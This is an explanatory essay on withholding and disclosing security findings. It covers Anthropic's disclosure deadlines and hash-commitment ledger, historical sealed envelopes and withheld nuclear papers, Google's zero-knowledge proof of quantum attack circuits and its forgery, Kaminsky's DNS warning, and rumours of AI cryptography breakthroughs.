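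### Whether a shorter deadline helps

Anthropic argues that a 90-day deadline made sense when a flaw was likely to stay private for months, which it no longer is. But a shorter deadline reduces the danger only if maintainers meet it. Suppose a maintainer needs 60 days to patch a serious flaw. With a 90-day deadline, the formula gives a 1% to 4% chance that someone else finds the flaw before the patch is ready. With a 30-day deadline and no extension, the flaw becomes public a month before the patch is ready.

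Even if others found a third of flaws within 90 days, they would find only about 24% within 60 days, so most flaws would still be private when the patch arrived. On these figures, the case for a 30-day deadline depends on maintainers working faster under pressure, or on rediscovery having become much more common than even Samba's experience suggests. Publishing a flaw before there is a patch can still help, since users can sometimes switch off the affected feature. Anthropic may have better evidence of rediscovery than it has released, and publishing its own rediscovery rate would help others judge the change.

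The deadline has not brought quick repairs so far. Anthropic is still withholding serious flaws it reported more than 90 days ago, past their existing deadline, and has given the maintainers another 30 days before it publishes them. As Zorz (2026) points out in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, these flaws have already gone unfixed past a deadline three times as long as the new one.

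### When findings outrun repairs

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of flaws Anthropic had reported rose by 3,491, more than six times the rise of 532 in the number it knew had been patched. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to fix the flaws already reported, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is probably smaller, because maintainers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic's knowledge and some reports will turn out to be wrong.

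A deadline works best against a company that could fix a flaw but would rather not spend the money. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and a deadline doesn't give them more time to work. Stanley (2026), who coordinates security reports for large open-source projects, wrote that their processes were "bursting at the seams". According to iTnews, the developer Greg Dahlman argued that AI had made flaws much easier to find without making them equally easy to repair, and that shorter embargoes would not fix this.

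Poor severity ratings make the work harder. Help Net Security reported that Claude Mythos Preview rated eight of 27 published flaws critical, but only one kept that rating after outside scoring and review by maintainers. A maintainer who followed the model's ratings would have spent time on the wrong flaws first.

Companies that find flaws can do more of the repair work. Anthropic suggests a patch when it can, and agrees on a manageable pace with a project's maintainers before sending them many reports. In June 2026 the Linux Foundation launched Akrites, which gives critical open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process. Its founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, promised money and engineers.

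Akrites keeps flaws confidential until they are fixed, and some developers think this is a mistake. Corbet, who writes about Linux, argued that flaws AI models can find are not really secret, so embargoes may only delay repairs. If maintainers worked in the open, more people could help and nobody would have to manage private lists. But Bagnall pointed out that AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch or an announcement, so it matters more that everyone who uses the code can patch it at the same time. He suggested that projects might need different rules, since a cloud system that takes engineers months to upgrade needs an embargo much more than a browser that updates itself overnight.

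Sending reports at a pace that maintainers can manage delays disclosure, because the deadline starts only when Anthropic sends the report. The outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but Anthropic had sent maintainers only 1,862 of those the firms had reviewed. Some of the others are duplicates or flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix, but Anthropic says that many more are real and still waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. These findings remain sealed with no end date, although Anthropic's public ledger of hashes records that many of them exist.

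Anthropic therefore decides which projects hear about their flaws first. In their April 2026 essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie objected to one company choosing whose systems to defend first while other people suffer the consequences of what it misses. Anthropic does prioritise serious flaws. It could also limit how long it takes to tell a maintainer about a confirmed flaw, and publish the age of the oldest one still unreported.

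## Sealed envelopes and hash commitments

When the Second World War began in September 1939, the physicists Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski stopped publishing their research on nuclear chain reactions, in which each splitting atom releases particles that split others. They kept working in Paris and left a sealed letter with the French Academy of Sciences, according to Europhysics News (2009). If someone else later claimed the same discoveries, the three could have the letter opened and cite the date the academy received it. Anthropic uses short codes instead of envelopes for a similar purpose in its ledger of software flaws.

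### Envelopes in Paris and London

Anyone can leave a sealed envelope with the Académie des sciences, which received its first in 1735 and had more than 18,000 by 2012 (Pour la Science, 2013). Under the academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), staff write the date and a number on the envelope, in a register and on a receipt for the author. The author can take the envelope back unopened, or wait at least two years and ask a commission to open it. After 100 years the academy may open it without asking anyone, and may destroy whatever it thinks isn't worth keeping.

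The author gets a reliable date without publishing. Unlike a patent, an envelope gives the author no monopoly, so it mainly protects credit. In December 1846 the academy registered an envelope from Charles Jackson, an American, about using ether to prevent pain. It opened the envelope the following month and later, because of it, gave prizes to both Jackson and his rival William Morton. Most authors never ask for their envelopes to be opened, perhaps because nobody disputes their claims. The academy still gets about 50 new ones a year, an archivist there told The Connexion (*France's sealed scientific secrets are unlocked 100 years after submission*).

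In June 1940, as the German army occupied Paris, Halban and Kowarski escaped to England with their latest results. The Royal Society in London agreed to keep twelve of their papers sealed "until conditions allow" publication. According to Mills (2018), an archivist at the society, the papers explained what a nuclear reactor needed and how to make plutonium. James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, asked the society to hold one of them because publishing it would be "inadvisable".

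The war ended in 1945, but the envelopes stayed shut until 31 May 2007, when the physicist Brian Cox broke the wax seals to mark an anniversary of Chadwick's discovery. By then France had been running reactors for almost 60 years. The release rule set no date, and apparently nobody had the job of deciding when conditions allowed release.

### Withheld papers in America

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, had tried to organise something similar before the war. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes a plan that Szilard and his friends proposed to Joliot's team in the spring of 1939. Physicists would still send papers on chain reactions to journals, which would establish who had made each discovery first. The journals would delay printing them until there was no danger, and laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts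 privately.

British scientists promised support, but Joliot's team refused. They doubted that everyone would comply, and feared losing credit and research money to anyone who published first. They had also seen a news report that wrongly implied an American group had already published their main result. They published their next paper that April, and it helped prompt physicists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan, which is consistent with the unilateralist's curse.

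Szilard then withheld his own work. In February 1940 he sent a paper on reactors to the *Physical Review*, an American journal, and asked the editors to hold it until further notice. That May, Louis Turner of Princeton University sent him a draft for the same journal. Turner (1940), in *Letter to Leo Szilard*, suggested that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which he expected to split in the way a bomb requires. Szilard persuaded him to have the journal delay publishing the draft.

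In June two physicists at Berkeley, who had not seen the connection with bombs, published a result that was the first step towards the same element. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already asking journal editors to send uranium papers to a committee before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order.

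The physicists kept at least one potentially important result from Germany. Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon would work in a reactor, and a senior colleague, George Pegram, persuaded Fermi not to publish the measurement. German scientists later got the measurement wrong and gave up on carbon. Weart thinks publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

After the war the authors got their credit. In March 1946 the journal's editor, John Tate, prepared to publish 18 letters and articles that physicists had withheld, and many of them appeared that April. APS News' *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (2024) describes the letters in which Tate checked whether publishing them was wise. One of the withheld papers was Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues (1946), *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium*. According to a printed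 note, the journal received it on 28 January 1941 and the authors voluntarily withheld it until the end of the war. Glenn Seaborg and Edwin McMillan shared a Nobel Prize in 1951 for their work on elements heavier than uranium.

Submitting a paper to a journal was less private than sealing it in an envelope. Editors and committee members read the American papers, so they could judge the danger and pass useful results to other researchers. The authors had to trust them not to leak the contents or steal the credit. Going unpublished was also a greater sacrifice for young authors. Szilard had suggested supplementing the salaries of physicists who had not yet made their names, since they needed publications most.

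### What Georgy Flerov noticed

A record of the submission date does not hide the gap that withheld papers leave in the journals. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet nuclear physicist, was serving in the Red Army when he noticed that articles on nuclear physics had disappeared from recent foreign journals. He concluded that Western scientists were working on nuclear weapons in secret, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge that Soviet research resume (Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*). The army recalled him from the front in 1943.

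Soviet intelligence had also confirmed the Western project by then, so Flerov's letter may not have been decisive. But his reasoning was sound. The physicists had hidden their methods but not the fact that they were hiding something, and anyone who read the journals could see the evidence. During the war TIME reported that American scientific publications had adopted "voluntary censorship", and that the *Physical Review* now appeared once a month instead of twice because so little new research was free of secrecy.

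### How a hash replaces an envelope

A scientist can now prove that a document existed by a certain date without giving it to anyone. To make this "hash commitment", she runs the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code. When she later releases the document, anyone can run it through the same function and compare the codes. If she has changed even a comma, the codes will almost certainly differ.

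Suppose the designer who discovered how to open the locked diaries writes a note explaining the trick and prints the note's hash code in a newspaper on 1 March. In June a rival claims to have found the trick first. When the designer publishes her note, readers can recompute the code and confirm that she had written those exact words by 1 March, but they can't tell how much earlier she wrote them.

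A good commitment has two properties:

- It is *binding* if the author can't later produce a different document that fits the same code.
- It is *hiding* if nobody can learn anything about the document from the code.

A sealed envelope is binding because the academy keeps it and would notice a broken seal. It is hiding because the paper is opaque and someone guards the archive. A hash commitment gets both properties from mathematics. To cheat, the author would need two documents, *x* and *y*, with the same hash *H*:

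*H*(*x*) = *H*(*y*), where *x* ≠ *y*

Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a function that produces 512-bit codes, normally written as 128 letters and digits. Two different documents with the same code must exist, since there are more possible documents than codes, but finding such a pair by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts, a 78-digit number. No known method is meaningfully faster.

A thief who steals the hash also can't read the finding from it. Joliot's team had left their letter in Paris, and it was presumably still there when the German army arrived. But an archive preserves the document as well as the date. Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sent the academy a notebook in a sealed envelope in February 1940 and died a few months later. His brother allowed the academy to open it in 2000, and mathematicians recognised Doeblin as a pioneer in the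 study of random motion. If he had published only a hash and the notebook had been lost, nobody could have recovered his work.

### Why a short message needs a random addition

Hashing alone does not hide a message that someone can guess. Suppose a regulator asks the diary company whether every lock it sells has the fault, and the company publishes the hash of its answer, which is either "yes" or "no". A reader can learn the answer in less than a second by hashing both words and seeing which result matches the published hash.

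The remedy is to add a long random string, *r*, before hashing:

code = *H*("yes" + *r*)

The company keeps *r* secret until it reveals the answer, then publishes both. If *r* is 128 random bits, a reader who wants to test "yes" would have to try up to 2^128 strings. Trying them all at a trillion a second would take about ten billion billion years. The company still can't switch its answer, because it would have to find another string that made "no" produce the same code.

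Longer messages can be guessable too. A sentence saying that a lock opens in a whole number of seconds from 1 to 60 has only 60 possible versions. An AI company would have the same problem if it hashed a standard form stating which of five danger levels its model had reached.

### Inside Anthropic's ledger

On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's ledger had 7,349 entries, each with a hash of one finding's details. The ledger covers flaws the company has reported or plans to report to maintainers.

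The hashed record contains the finding's identifier, the project's name, a title, the type of flaw, its location and the version of the code. It also contains the times when Anthropic discovered the flaw and created the record, severity ratings from Anthropic's model Claude and from an outside security firm, a description, technical details and steps to reproduce the flaw. Anthropic leaves a field empty if it did not know the information when it computed the hash or chose not to commit to it.

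The record contains a separate hash of the file that demonstrates the attack, but not the file itself. Anthropic can therefore publish the record, withhold the file, and still prove later that it had the file all along. It can commit to two of a finding's four layers, the method and the artefact, together but release them separately.

Anthropic's list of fields does not include a random addition. This probably matters little for a full record, since an outsider would have to guess pages of technical text word for word. Even someone who had found the same flaw would describe it differently. Identifiers end in eight characters that look random, but these allow at most a few trillion combinations, too few to protect an otherwise predictable record. Adding a long random string to every record would take almost no effort and remove the need to judge which records are guessable.

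Anthropic reveals each finding in stages.

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| After it sends the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| After the disclosure window closes | Also the identifier, project and type of flaw, with a link to a page about the finding |

The ledger marks an entry "disclosed" once the maintainer has the report, which can mislead readers because the public still doesn't know which software is affected. Readers can see severity ratings at that point, however. Of the ten newest entries on 2 November, nine were flaws that both Claude and an outside firm had rated high.

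To check a finding after its window closes, a reader downloads the record from the finding's page, computes its SHA-3-512 hash and compares the result with the ledger. Anthropic fixes the order of the fields and removes the spaces between them, because a stray space would change the hash. If an outside firm has since changed its severity rating, the page shows the new rating beside the one in the sealed record, so Anthropic can't pretend the first assessment was right.

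Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records and warns that this date may be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed the entry, so readers have only the company's word for it. An outsider who saved a copy of the ledger on 2 November can show that an entry existed by then. Anthropic also publishes a hash of the data behind each dated version of the page, which makes later changes easier to detect if somebody kept the earlier hash. The French academy records the date itself instead of relying on the author.

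### Withdrawn and duplicate entries

Anthropic never removes a hash, but it marks some entries as withdrawn. It may withdraw an entry because it has retracted the finding or learned that the flaw was already known. It also withdraws an entry when it edits the details, because the edited record has a new hash and needs a new entry. The number of entries is therefore not a count of distinct flaws.

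If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the ledger keeps the hash and the commitment date and strikes the entry through. If Anthropic withdraws it after revealing it, the finding's page normally stays up with the date of withdrawal and the reason. Occasionally Anthropic may instead cancel the publication, taking down the report and the record that readers would need to check the hash but leaving the hash and the identifiers.

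Anthropic marks an entry as a "duplicate" when two of its own findings turn out to be the same flaw. It publishes the details under one entry. If it marks the other as a duplicate before revealing the finding, that entry shows only the hash and the commitment date. After a reveal, the duplicate keeps its identifier and links to the other finding if that also has an entry.

These marks are better than silent deletion, which would let a company erase its mistakes. But when Anthropic closes an entry before opening it, outsiders can't check the explanation. An auditor could check it by reading a random sample of the closed records and confirming that they match their hashes and really were retractions or duplicates.

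### False, missing and unopened findings

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N rays. Over two years he presented 14 notes on the rays to the academy, and for four of them he had first deposited a sealed envelope with a very similar title. Other researchers also deposited envelopes about N rays. Then an American physicist, Robert Wood, secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, and Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays. N rays did not exist. If they had, the envelopes' reliable dates would have settled who deserved credit for the work.

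A hash has the same limitation, because the hash of a report on a false alarm looks just like the hash of a report on a serious flaw. Evidence that a flaw is real has to come from elsewhere, such as an outside firm that reproduces it or a maintainer who fixes it. Cryptographers can sometimes prove that a hidden result is true, but that takes a different technique.

Readers also cannot tell what is missing from the ledger. By November, Anthropic's models had found about five times as many possible flaws as the ledger listed, though outside firms had yet to review most of them. If the company decided never to report a real flaw, it would have no reason under its own rules to list it, and readers could not detect the omission from the published hashes.

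A dishonest author can also commit to contradictory claims. The diary designer could publish one hash for a note predicting that a competitor's lock will fail and another for a note predicting that it won't, then open only the note that proves right. A permanent list helps, since readers can see how many entries remain closed and ask why. Requiring the author to account for every entry by a fixed date would help more.

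Publishing a hash doesn't oblige anyone to reveal the document behind it. The French academy can open an envelope after a century without the author's consent, but the public can't recover the findings from the hashes in Anthropic's ledger. An entry can stay at the first stage indefinitely, because no deadline starts until the company sends a report. If Anthropic lost the records or closed, maintainers would still have the reports they had received, but the hashes for unreported findings could be useless. Anthropic could guard against this by leaving encrypted copies with a custodian, who would release them to the maintainers under stated conditions. This would add escrow to the commitment, but someone might steal the copies.

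Anthropic and OpenAI's joint statement of 5 December 2026 about cryptographic weaknesses mentions no hash. The companies had already announced that the findings existed, so publishing a hash of the findings combined with random data would have revealed nothing more about them. It would have shown only that a document existed by 5 December, not the exact discovery dates, which the companies wanted to withhold. If either company later released its findings, readers could have checked that it had not improved them since. Until then, readers would still have had to take the companies' word that the weaknesses were real.

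## Zero-knowledge proofs of a withheld result

A hash can't show that a hidden finding, such as the one OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December 2026, is real. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else about the evidence for it. In March 2026, researchers at Google used one to show that they had a more efficient design for a future attack on the cryptography behind Bitcoin. They kept the design secret, but a French researcher published a similar one about two months later.

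### Twenty locked diaries

Suppose the designer who discovered how to open the locked diaries wants to convince a shopkeeper without explaining the trick. The shopkeeper tosses a coin in another room, writes "heads" or "tails" in a diary, locks it and hands it to the designer. She takes it behind a screen and calls out the word. A bluffer would be right half the time by luck, so the shopkeeper repeats the test with new tosses. The chance of guessing 20 tosses in a row correctly is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million.

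The shopkeeper has good reason to believe her, but he knows no more about the trick than before, because she has only told him words he wrote himself. Cryptographers call such a test *sound* if a bluffer almost always fails it, and *zero-knowledge* if the person checking could have produced the whole record alone. The shopkeeper could have listed 20 coin tosses and claimed that she called them all correctly, so his list would convince nobody else. A researcher who wants to convince everyone needs a proof that strangers can check later without taking part.

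### Running a public program on a secret input

The researcher can publish a checking program, run it on the secret, and prove that it gave the stated output. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026), an article by the computer security company Trail of Bits, gives the example of a program that adds two numbers. Someone runs it on 2 and 3 and publishes the answer, 5, with a proof. Anyone can confirm that the program ran properly and produced 5, but can't tell whether the inputs were 2 and 3 or 1 and 4.

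To make the proof, software simulates a computer running the program and records the computer's state after every step. Each state must follow from the one before it by fixed rules. The software turns those rules into equations and proves that the whole record satisfies them, without publishing the record. Google used the tool SP1, which splits a run of billions of steps into pieces of about four million instructions, proves each piece and combines the results into one short proof.

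The program can also output a pass or fail result, for example on whether a secret design works and stays within a set resource limit. Outsiders can read the program to judge whether its test is meaningful, even though they can't inspect the design.

### What Google announced

A Bitcoin owner approves a payment with a private key, and everyone else checks the approval with a matching public key. Elliptic-curve cryptography makes it impractical for an ordinary computer to work out the private key from the public one. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could do it. Nobody has built one that large, but researchers keep designing versions of the attack that would need a smaller machine.

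Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) announced two such designs on 30 March in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*. They measured the resources each design needs in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, which are resource-intensive basic operations that largely determine how long the attack takes. One design needs at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other at most 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A leading design from 2023 needed about 200 million gates and roughly twice as many logical qubits.

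Each logical qubit consists of hundreds of less reliable physical ones. The team estimated that either design could run in minutes on a machine with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than previous estimates. If the machine did half the calculation in advance, it could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public one. Bitcoin takes ten minutes on average to record a payment, so a thief might be able to redirect the money first.

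The same team had published its earlier attack designs in full. This time it withheld the circuits, the detailed sequences of operations, because they might help an attacker and because elliptic-curve cryptography is exceptionally hard to replace. But the researchers wanted to publish the resources an attack would need, because people who think an attack is far off may delay switching to post-quantum cryptography, which should resist quantum computers.

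The researchers also thought a figure without evidence could do harm. A cryptocurrency is worth something only while people trust it, so an unsupported claim that someone could soon break it might itself be an attack. So they published a zero-knowledge proof with the figures. Babbush and Neven (2026), in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, wrote that Google had consulted the US government, and urged other research teams to do the same. The team gave no date or condition for releasing the circuits when it explained its decision.

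### What the proof covered

The full attack repeats one smaller calculation, called point addition, 28 times. The proof covers only a circuit for that calculation. It shows that the team had a circuit matching a published hash, that the circuit stayed within stated limits, and that it gave the right answer on 9,024 test inputs. For the low-memory design, the limits were 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates. Each addition also needs about 200,000 gates to look up values in a table, so the gates for the whole attack come to about:

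28 × (2,700,000 + 196,608) ≈ 81 million

This is within the 90 million that Google announced. Symbolic Software, a cryptography company, points out in *Recommending Post-Quantum Native Design Under Epistemic Duress* (2026) that the proof does not cover the step from one addition to the whole attack. The company thought the step reasonable because it uses well-known methods. The estimate of 500,000 physical qubits is less certain because it assumes engineers can keep error rates low in a machine far larger than any they have built.

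The checking program hashes the circuit file and uses the result to generate the test inputs. Any change to the file produces a different set of inputs, so the team can't see the test until it has finished the circuit. If the team had chosen the inputs itself, it could have picked ones that its circuit handled correctly.

The test can still miss rare errors. If a circuit is wrong on a fraction *e* of all inputs, its chance of passing 9,024 random tests is:

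*P* = (1 − *e*)^9024

| Share of inputs the circuit gets wrong | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1% | About 1 in 2^131, a 40-digit number |
| 0.1% | About 1 in 8,300 |
| 0.01% | About 41% |

A designer can also keep retrying in private and publish only a pass, because changing the file in a way that doesn't affect the calculation produces a new test. At an error rate of 0.1%, that would take about 8,300 attempts, which a computer can manage.

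*ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a public contest to improve such circuits, which used a similar test. One entry passed on all 9,024 of its own test inputs but failed on 0.192% of 100,000 fresh ones. A circuit with that error rate would pass by luck about once in 34 million tries, and contestants searched for versions of their circuits that drew favourable tests. Babbush and colleagues claimed only that their circuits were right on at least 99% of inputs. Retrying can't realistically get a circuit with a lower success rate than that through the test.

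Rare errors matter little here because a quantum computer performs the addition on many values at once. According to Babbush and colleagues, if 1% of those values end up in the wrong place, the attack fails at most 1% of the time. If each of 28 additions had an error rate of 0.1% and the errors added up, the total would still be less than 3%. The attacker can also check a private key against the public one immediately and rerun the attack if the key is wrong. Symbolic Software still wanted a fuller analysis of how errors build up across the additions, which the paper does not spell out.

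### The forged proof

Google's short proof itself relies on elliptic curves, so someone with a large quantum computer could forge such a proof, as the team acknowledged. On 17 April Trail of Bits announced that it had forged one using ordinary computers.

Keegan Ryan, who works there, found errors in Google's checking program and prepared an input that made it miscount. The resulting proof was for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, which would have beaten both of Google's designs. Google's original verification code accepted the proof, and nothing in it distinguished it from proof of a real advance. An expert would know that no circuit can perform this calculation without Toffoli gates, but the same errors would have let a forger choose a more believable number.

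The proof system had worked as intended, since the checking program had accepted Ryan's input, but errors in that program made it misidentify the input. Google fixed the errors, and the team posted a revised paper on 15 April. For about two weeks, the published proof could not rule out a fake, so readers were still relying on Google's reputation. The forgery did not show that Google's circuits were fake or that its figures were wrong.

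Ryan could find the errors only because Google had published the checking program with thorough instructions. If Google had also kept the program secret, the errors would probably have remained, and outsiders would have had no way to judge what a pass meant. Trail of Bits concluded that such proofs don't remove the need for trust. Instead of trusting the scientists' opinion of the secret, people have to trust the programmers who wrote the checker and the tools that ran it.

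Symbolic Software had already warned against judging the method by Google's use of it, because it considered Google very credible. If proofs of this kind become normal, less honest people will publish them too. For instance, someone who had bet against a cryptocurrency could profit from a convincing forgery even if experts exposed it within days.

### Schrottenloher's circuits

On 1 June, 63 days after Google's announcement, André Schrottenloher of Inria, a French research institute, published *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026). The paper describes two circuits that need about the same resources as Google's. Schrottenloher released the design and the code.

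| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, low memory | At most 1,175 | At most 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates | At most 1,425 | At most 2.1 million |
| Schrottenloher, low memory | 1,192 | 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million |
| Public contest, version adapted for the full attack | 1,162 | 1.7 million |

The comparison is inexact because researchers count gates in slightly different ways and Google published only upper limits. *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (September 2026) could still compare its results only with those limits because Google had not disclosed the actual figures. Craig Gidney, who found the improvement behind Google's circuits, could make the comparison directly, and he confirmed that Schrottenloher had matched them and slightly reduced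 the number of gates.

Gidney (2026) explained in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that the proof leaked almost nothing, but the team had already revealed the key idea in a paper on a different quantum algorithm. Anyone who read that paper alongside the team's other work could work out the withheld result, and Schrottenloher did. Gidney and his colleagues knew about this weakness when they published the proof, and did not expect the secret to last the year. Anyone who plans to seal a finding should therefore first check what earlier papers have revealed.

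Schrottenloher's main stated reason for publishing was that earlier researchers in the field had made their results fully reproducible. He considered a full discussion of Google's case for secrecy outside the scope of his paper. One researcher who disagreed with the restriction was enough to end it, as in the unilateralist's curse.

The contest began on 30 May, two days before his paper appeared. Its organisers, at the company Eigen Labs, invited anyone to improve a point-addition circuit. More than 100 people took part, most of them with AI agents. By late July the best circuits were below Google's limits for both qubits and gates. Justin Drake of the Ethereum Foundation co-wrote both Google's paper and the paper about the contest.

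### Gidney's three objections

Gidney had planned to publish the improvement openly. After others questioned whether this was wise, he agreed to the zero-knowledge proof as a compromise, partly because he had always wanted to publish one. On the day Schrottenloher's paper came out, Gidney congratulated him and concluded, "We should just publish openly."

Gidney's first objection was that announcing a secret attracts attention to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thought publicity could multiply the number of people working on a problem by a hundred. The contest, which he describes as a direct consequence of Google's paper, supports his objection. But it is hard to say how much of the attention came from the secrecy, because a paper claiming that a quantum computer could steal bitcoin in nine minutes would have made news whether or not it included the circuits.

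He also argued that knowing a solution exists can be enough to find it. His example was George Dantzig, who as a student solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. Bostrom made the same point about the nuclear bomb. Competitors also learned from Google's announcement how good a circuit was possible, so they knew when to keep looking. "Zero-knowledge" covers only what the proof adds to the public statement, and the statement itself may already help a rival.

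The evidence is mixed. Schrottenloher succeeded after Google's announcement, but he was already an expert and had the earlier papers to work from. According to Long and colleagues, the contest's public record contains no sign that anyone found the key idea independently. Contestants used it only after Schrottenloher published it. But they had been working for only a few days by then and might have found it later.

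Gidney's last objection was that a proof identifies someone who knows the secret, whom criminals or a hostile government could then threaten. He thought it would be foolish to publish such a proof once large quantum computers existed. The proof could be published anonymously, since anyone can verify it without knowing who made it. On 31 May a contributor to the Bitcoin Development Mailinglist (2026) suggested that people who had used a quantum computer to break a key should be able to prove it anonymously and deny it later. But when the checking program turned out to be faulty, Google's reputation was the main reason to keep believing the claim, and an anonymous researcher would have had no reputation to rely on.

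### Whether secrecy gave defenders time

The case for withholding the circuits is that defenders need time to switch to post-quantum cryptography. Google planned to finish its own switch by 2029, and a draft from the US standards agency would forbid the old methods only after 2035. To help, the secret had to last until defenders had switched, or at least until shortly before someone could build a quantum computer able to run the circuits. The secret lasted 63 days, and nobody could have used the circuits during that time, so the delay probably prevented no attacks.

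More time to move their coins would not have helped some owners. Babbush and colleagues estimate that up to 2.3 million bitcoin are both vulnerable and dormant, in many cases because the owners have lost their private keys. Without the keys, nobody can move those coins to a safer system, so protecting them would require either keeping the circuits secret forever or changing Bitcoin's rules.

Keeping the result secret for longer might have done some good. Gidney put the probability that large quantum computers would exist within years between 10% and 50%. If one arrived early, an efficient circuit would let its owner attack sooner and with a smaller machine. But an organisation able to build a 500,000-qubit machine could probably also design a good circuit, or hire someone who could. Shevlane and Dafoe's worry about people who can apply a result but not discover it would matter more if companies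 rented out large quantum computers by the hour.

Defenders did benefit from the resource estimate, which they received on the first day. On 2 April Symbolic Software advised all its clients to use post-quantum cryptography in new systems. It called the evidence strong but not conclusive and asked other teams to reproduce the result, which Schrottenloher did two months later. Ivezic (2026), in *Google’s Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved*, argued that security teams could now rely on the figures because anyone could test the circuits. Ivezic's company sells advice on switching to post-quantum cryptography, but the argument is sound. If the circuits had been published in March, defenders would have had the same warning and better evidence for it.

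Gidney's conclusion seems right for these circuits, because the attack was not yet possible, the switch would take years, and the key idea was already in print. That does not mean every holder should publish. GCHQ kept public-key cryptography to itself for several years before others discovered it, and others might take as long to discover a finding that rests on unpublished ideas. The team expected someone to match its circuits within the year, though it could not have known exactly when.

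A zero-knowledge proof suits a flaw that people can repair quickly. If a software company refuses to believe its product is unsafe, a researcher could prove to customers that an attack exists while the company writes a patch. Sixty-three days of secrecy is enough time for many repairs. Trail of Bits added that defenders still need the details eventually. When Schrottenloher published, there was little left to keep secret, but no rule required Google to release its own circuits.

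## Public warnings that leave out the finding

In early 2008 Dan Kaminsky, an American security researcher, found a flaw in the domain name system, which turns the name of a website into the numerical address of the computer that hosts it. Attackers could use the flaw to send people to a fake copy of their bank's website. Most of the software that runs the system had the flaw, so Kaminsky and a small group of engineers met at Microsoft in March and agreed that the main suppliers would release their patches on the same day.

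They did so on 8 July. Kaminsky urged everyone to install the patches at once, but said he would not explain the flaw until a conference on 6 August. He asked other researchers not to speculate in public until then. When some experts doubted that he had found anything new, he told a few of them the details in private, and they vouched for him.

On 21 July Thomas Dullien, a researcher who did not know the details, posted a guess that came close. Matasano, a security company whose staff Kaminsky had briefed, then published a full explanation by mistake, ending the secrecy after 13 days instead of the planned 29. It deleted the post, but copies were already circulating, and attack code followed within days.

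Kaminsky's website let people test whether they were still at risk. The share found vulnerable fell from 86% in the first few days to 52% by 24 July. Although the people tested were not a random sample, the delay apparently gave many internet providers time to patch. About half of those tested were still exposed when the details came out.

### Advice that works without an explanation

People learn from a warning like Kaminsky's that a finding exists and what to do about it, but not how the attack works. Such a warning can succeed if the same remedy protects everyone, whatever the details of the attack.

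Without the finding, people can't tell how urgent the advice is. If the diary company told owners to buy its new model but refused to say what was wrong with the old one, they might suspect it just wanted to sell more diaries.

Kaminsky's remedy was a software update. In December 2026 the US government and several technology companies told organisations to speed up a much slower task, replacing much of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did so partly because of discoveries they would not describe.

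### Rumours and an empty page

On 25 November Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote on his blog that he was "virtually certain" that Anthropic and OpenAI had at least one "bombshell" about code-breaking, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rumors of AI Cryptography Breakthrough Spark Frenzy* (2026). Two days later he wrote that he had firm information that a theoretical result was coming, and that it would not endanger existing systems any time soon. He had also heard many rumours about other results, some of which would be an imminent danger if true. On social media the story soon became a claim that AI had broken a particular, widely used standard.

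Xinhua's *AI破解重要加密算法传闻搅动密码学界* (2026) describes a closed meeting of cryptographers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 17 November. An AI commentator looking for clues noticed that the organisers had listed a session about Anthropic's results and later renamed it "Discussion". Georgy Flerov had similarly drawn his conclusion from missing physics papers.

On 29 November a new body, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, appeared online. Its 21 members are cryptographers from universities and companies in the United States, Europe and Singapore, serving in a personal capacity. The group offers advice on disclosing a break in a cryptographic system, telling the people affected and preparing for the next one. Its website had a link labelled "Forthcoming statement", but the linked page contained no statement.

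An Anthropic engineer shared the link, and the speculation grew. Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that there was still no public evidence of a practical attack. The empty page was a poor warning because it gave people a reason to worry but nothing they could do about it.

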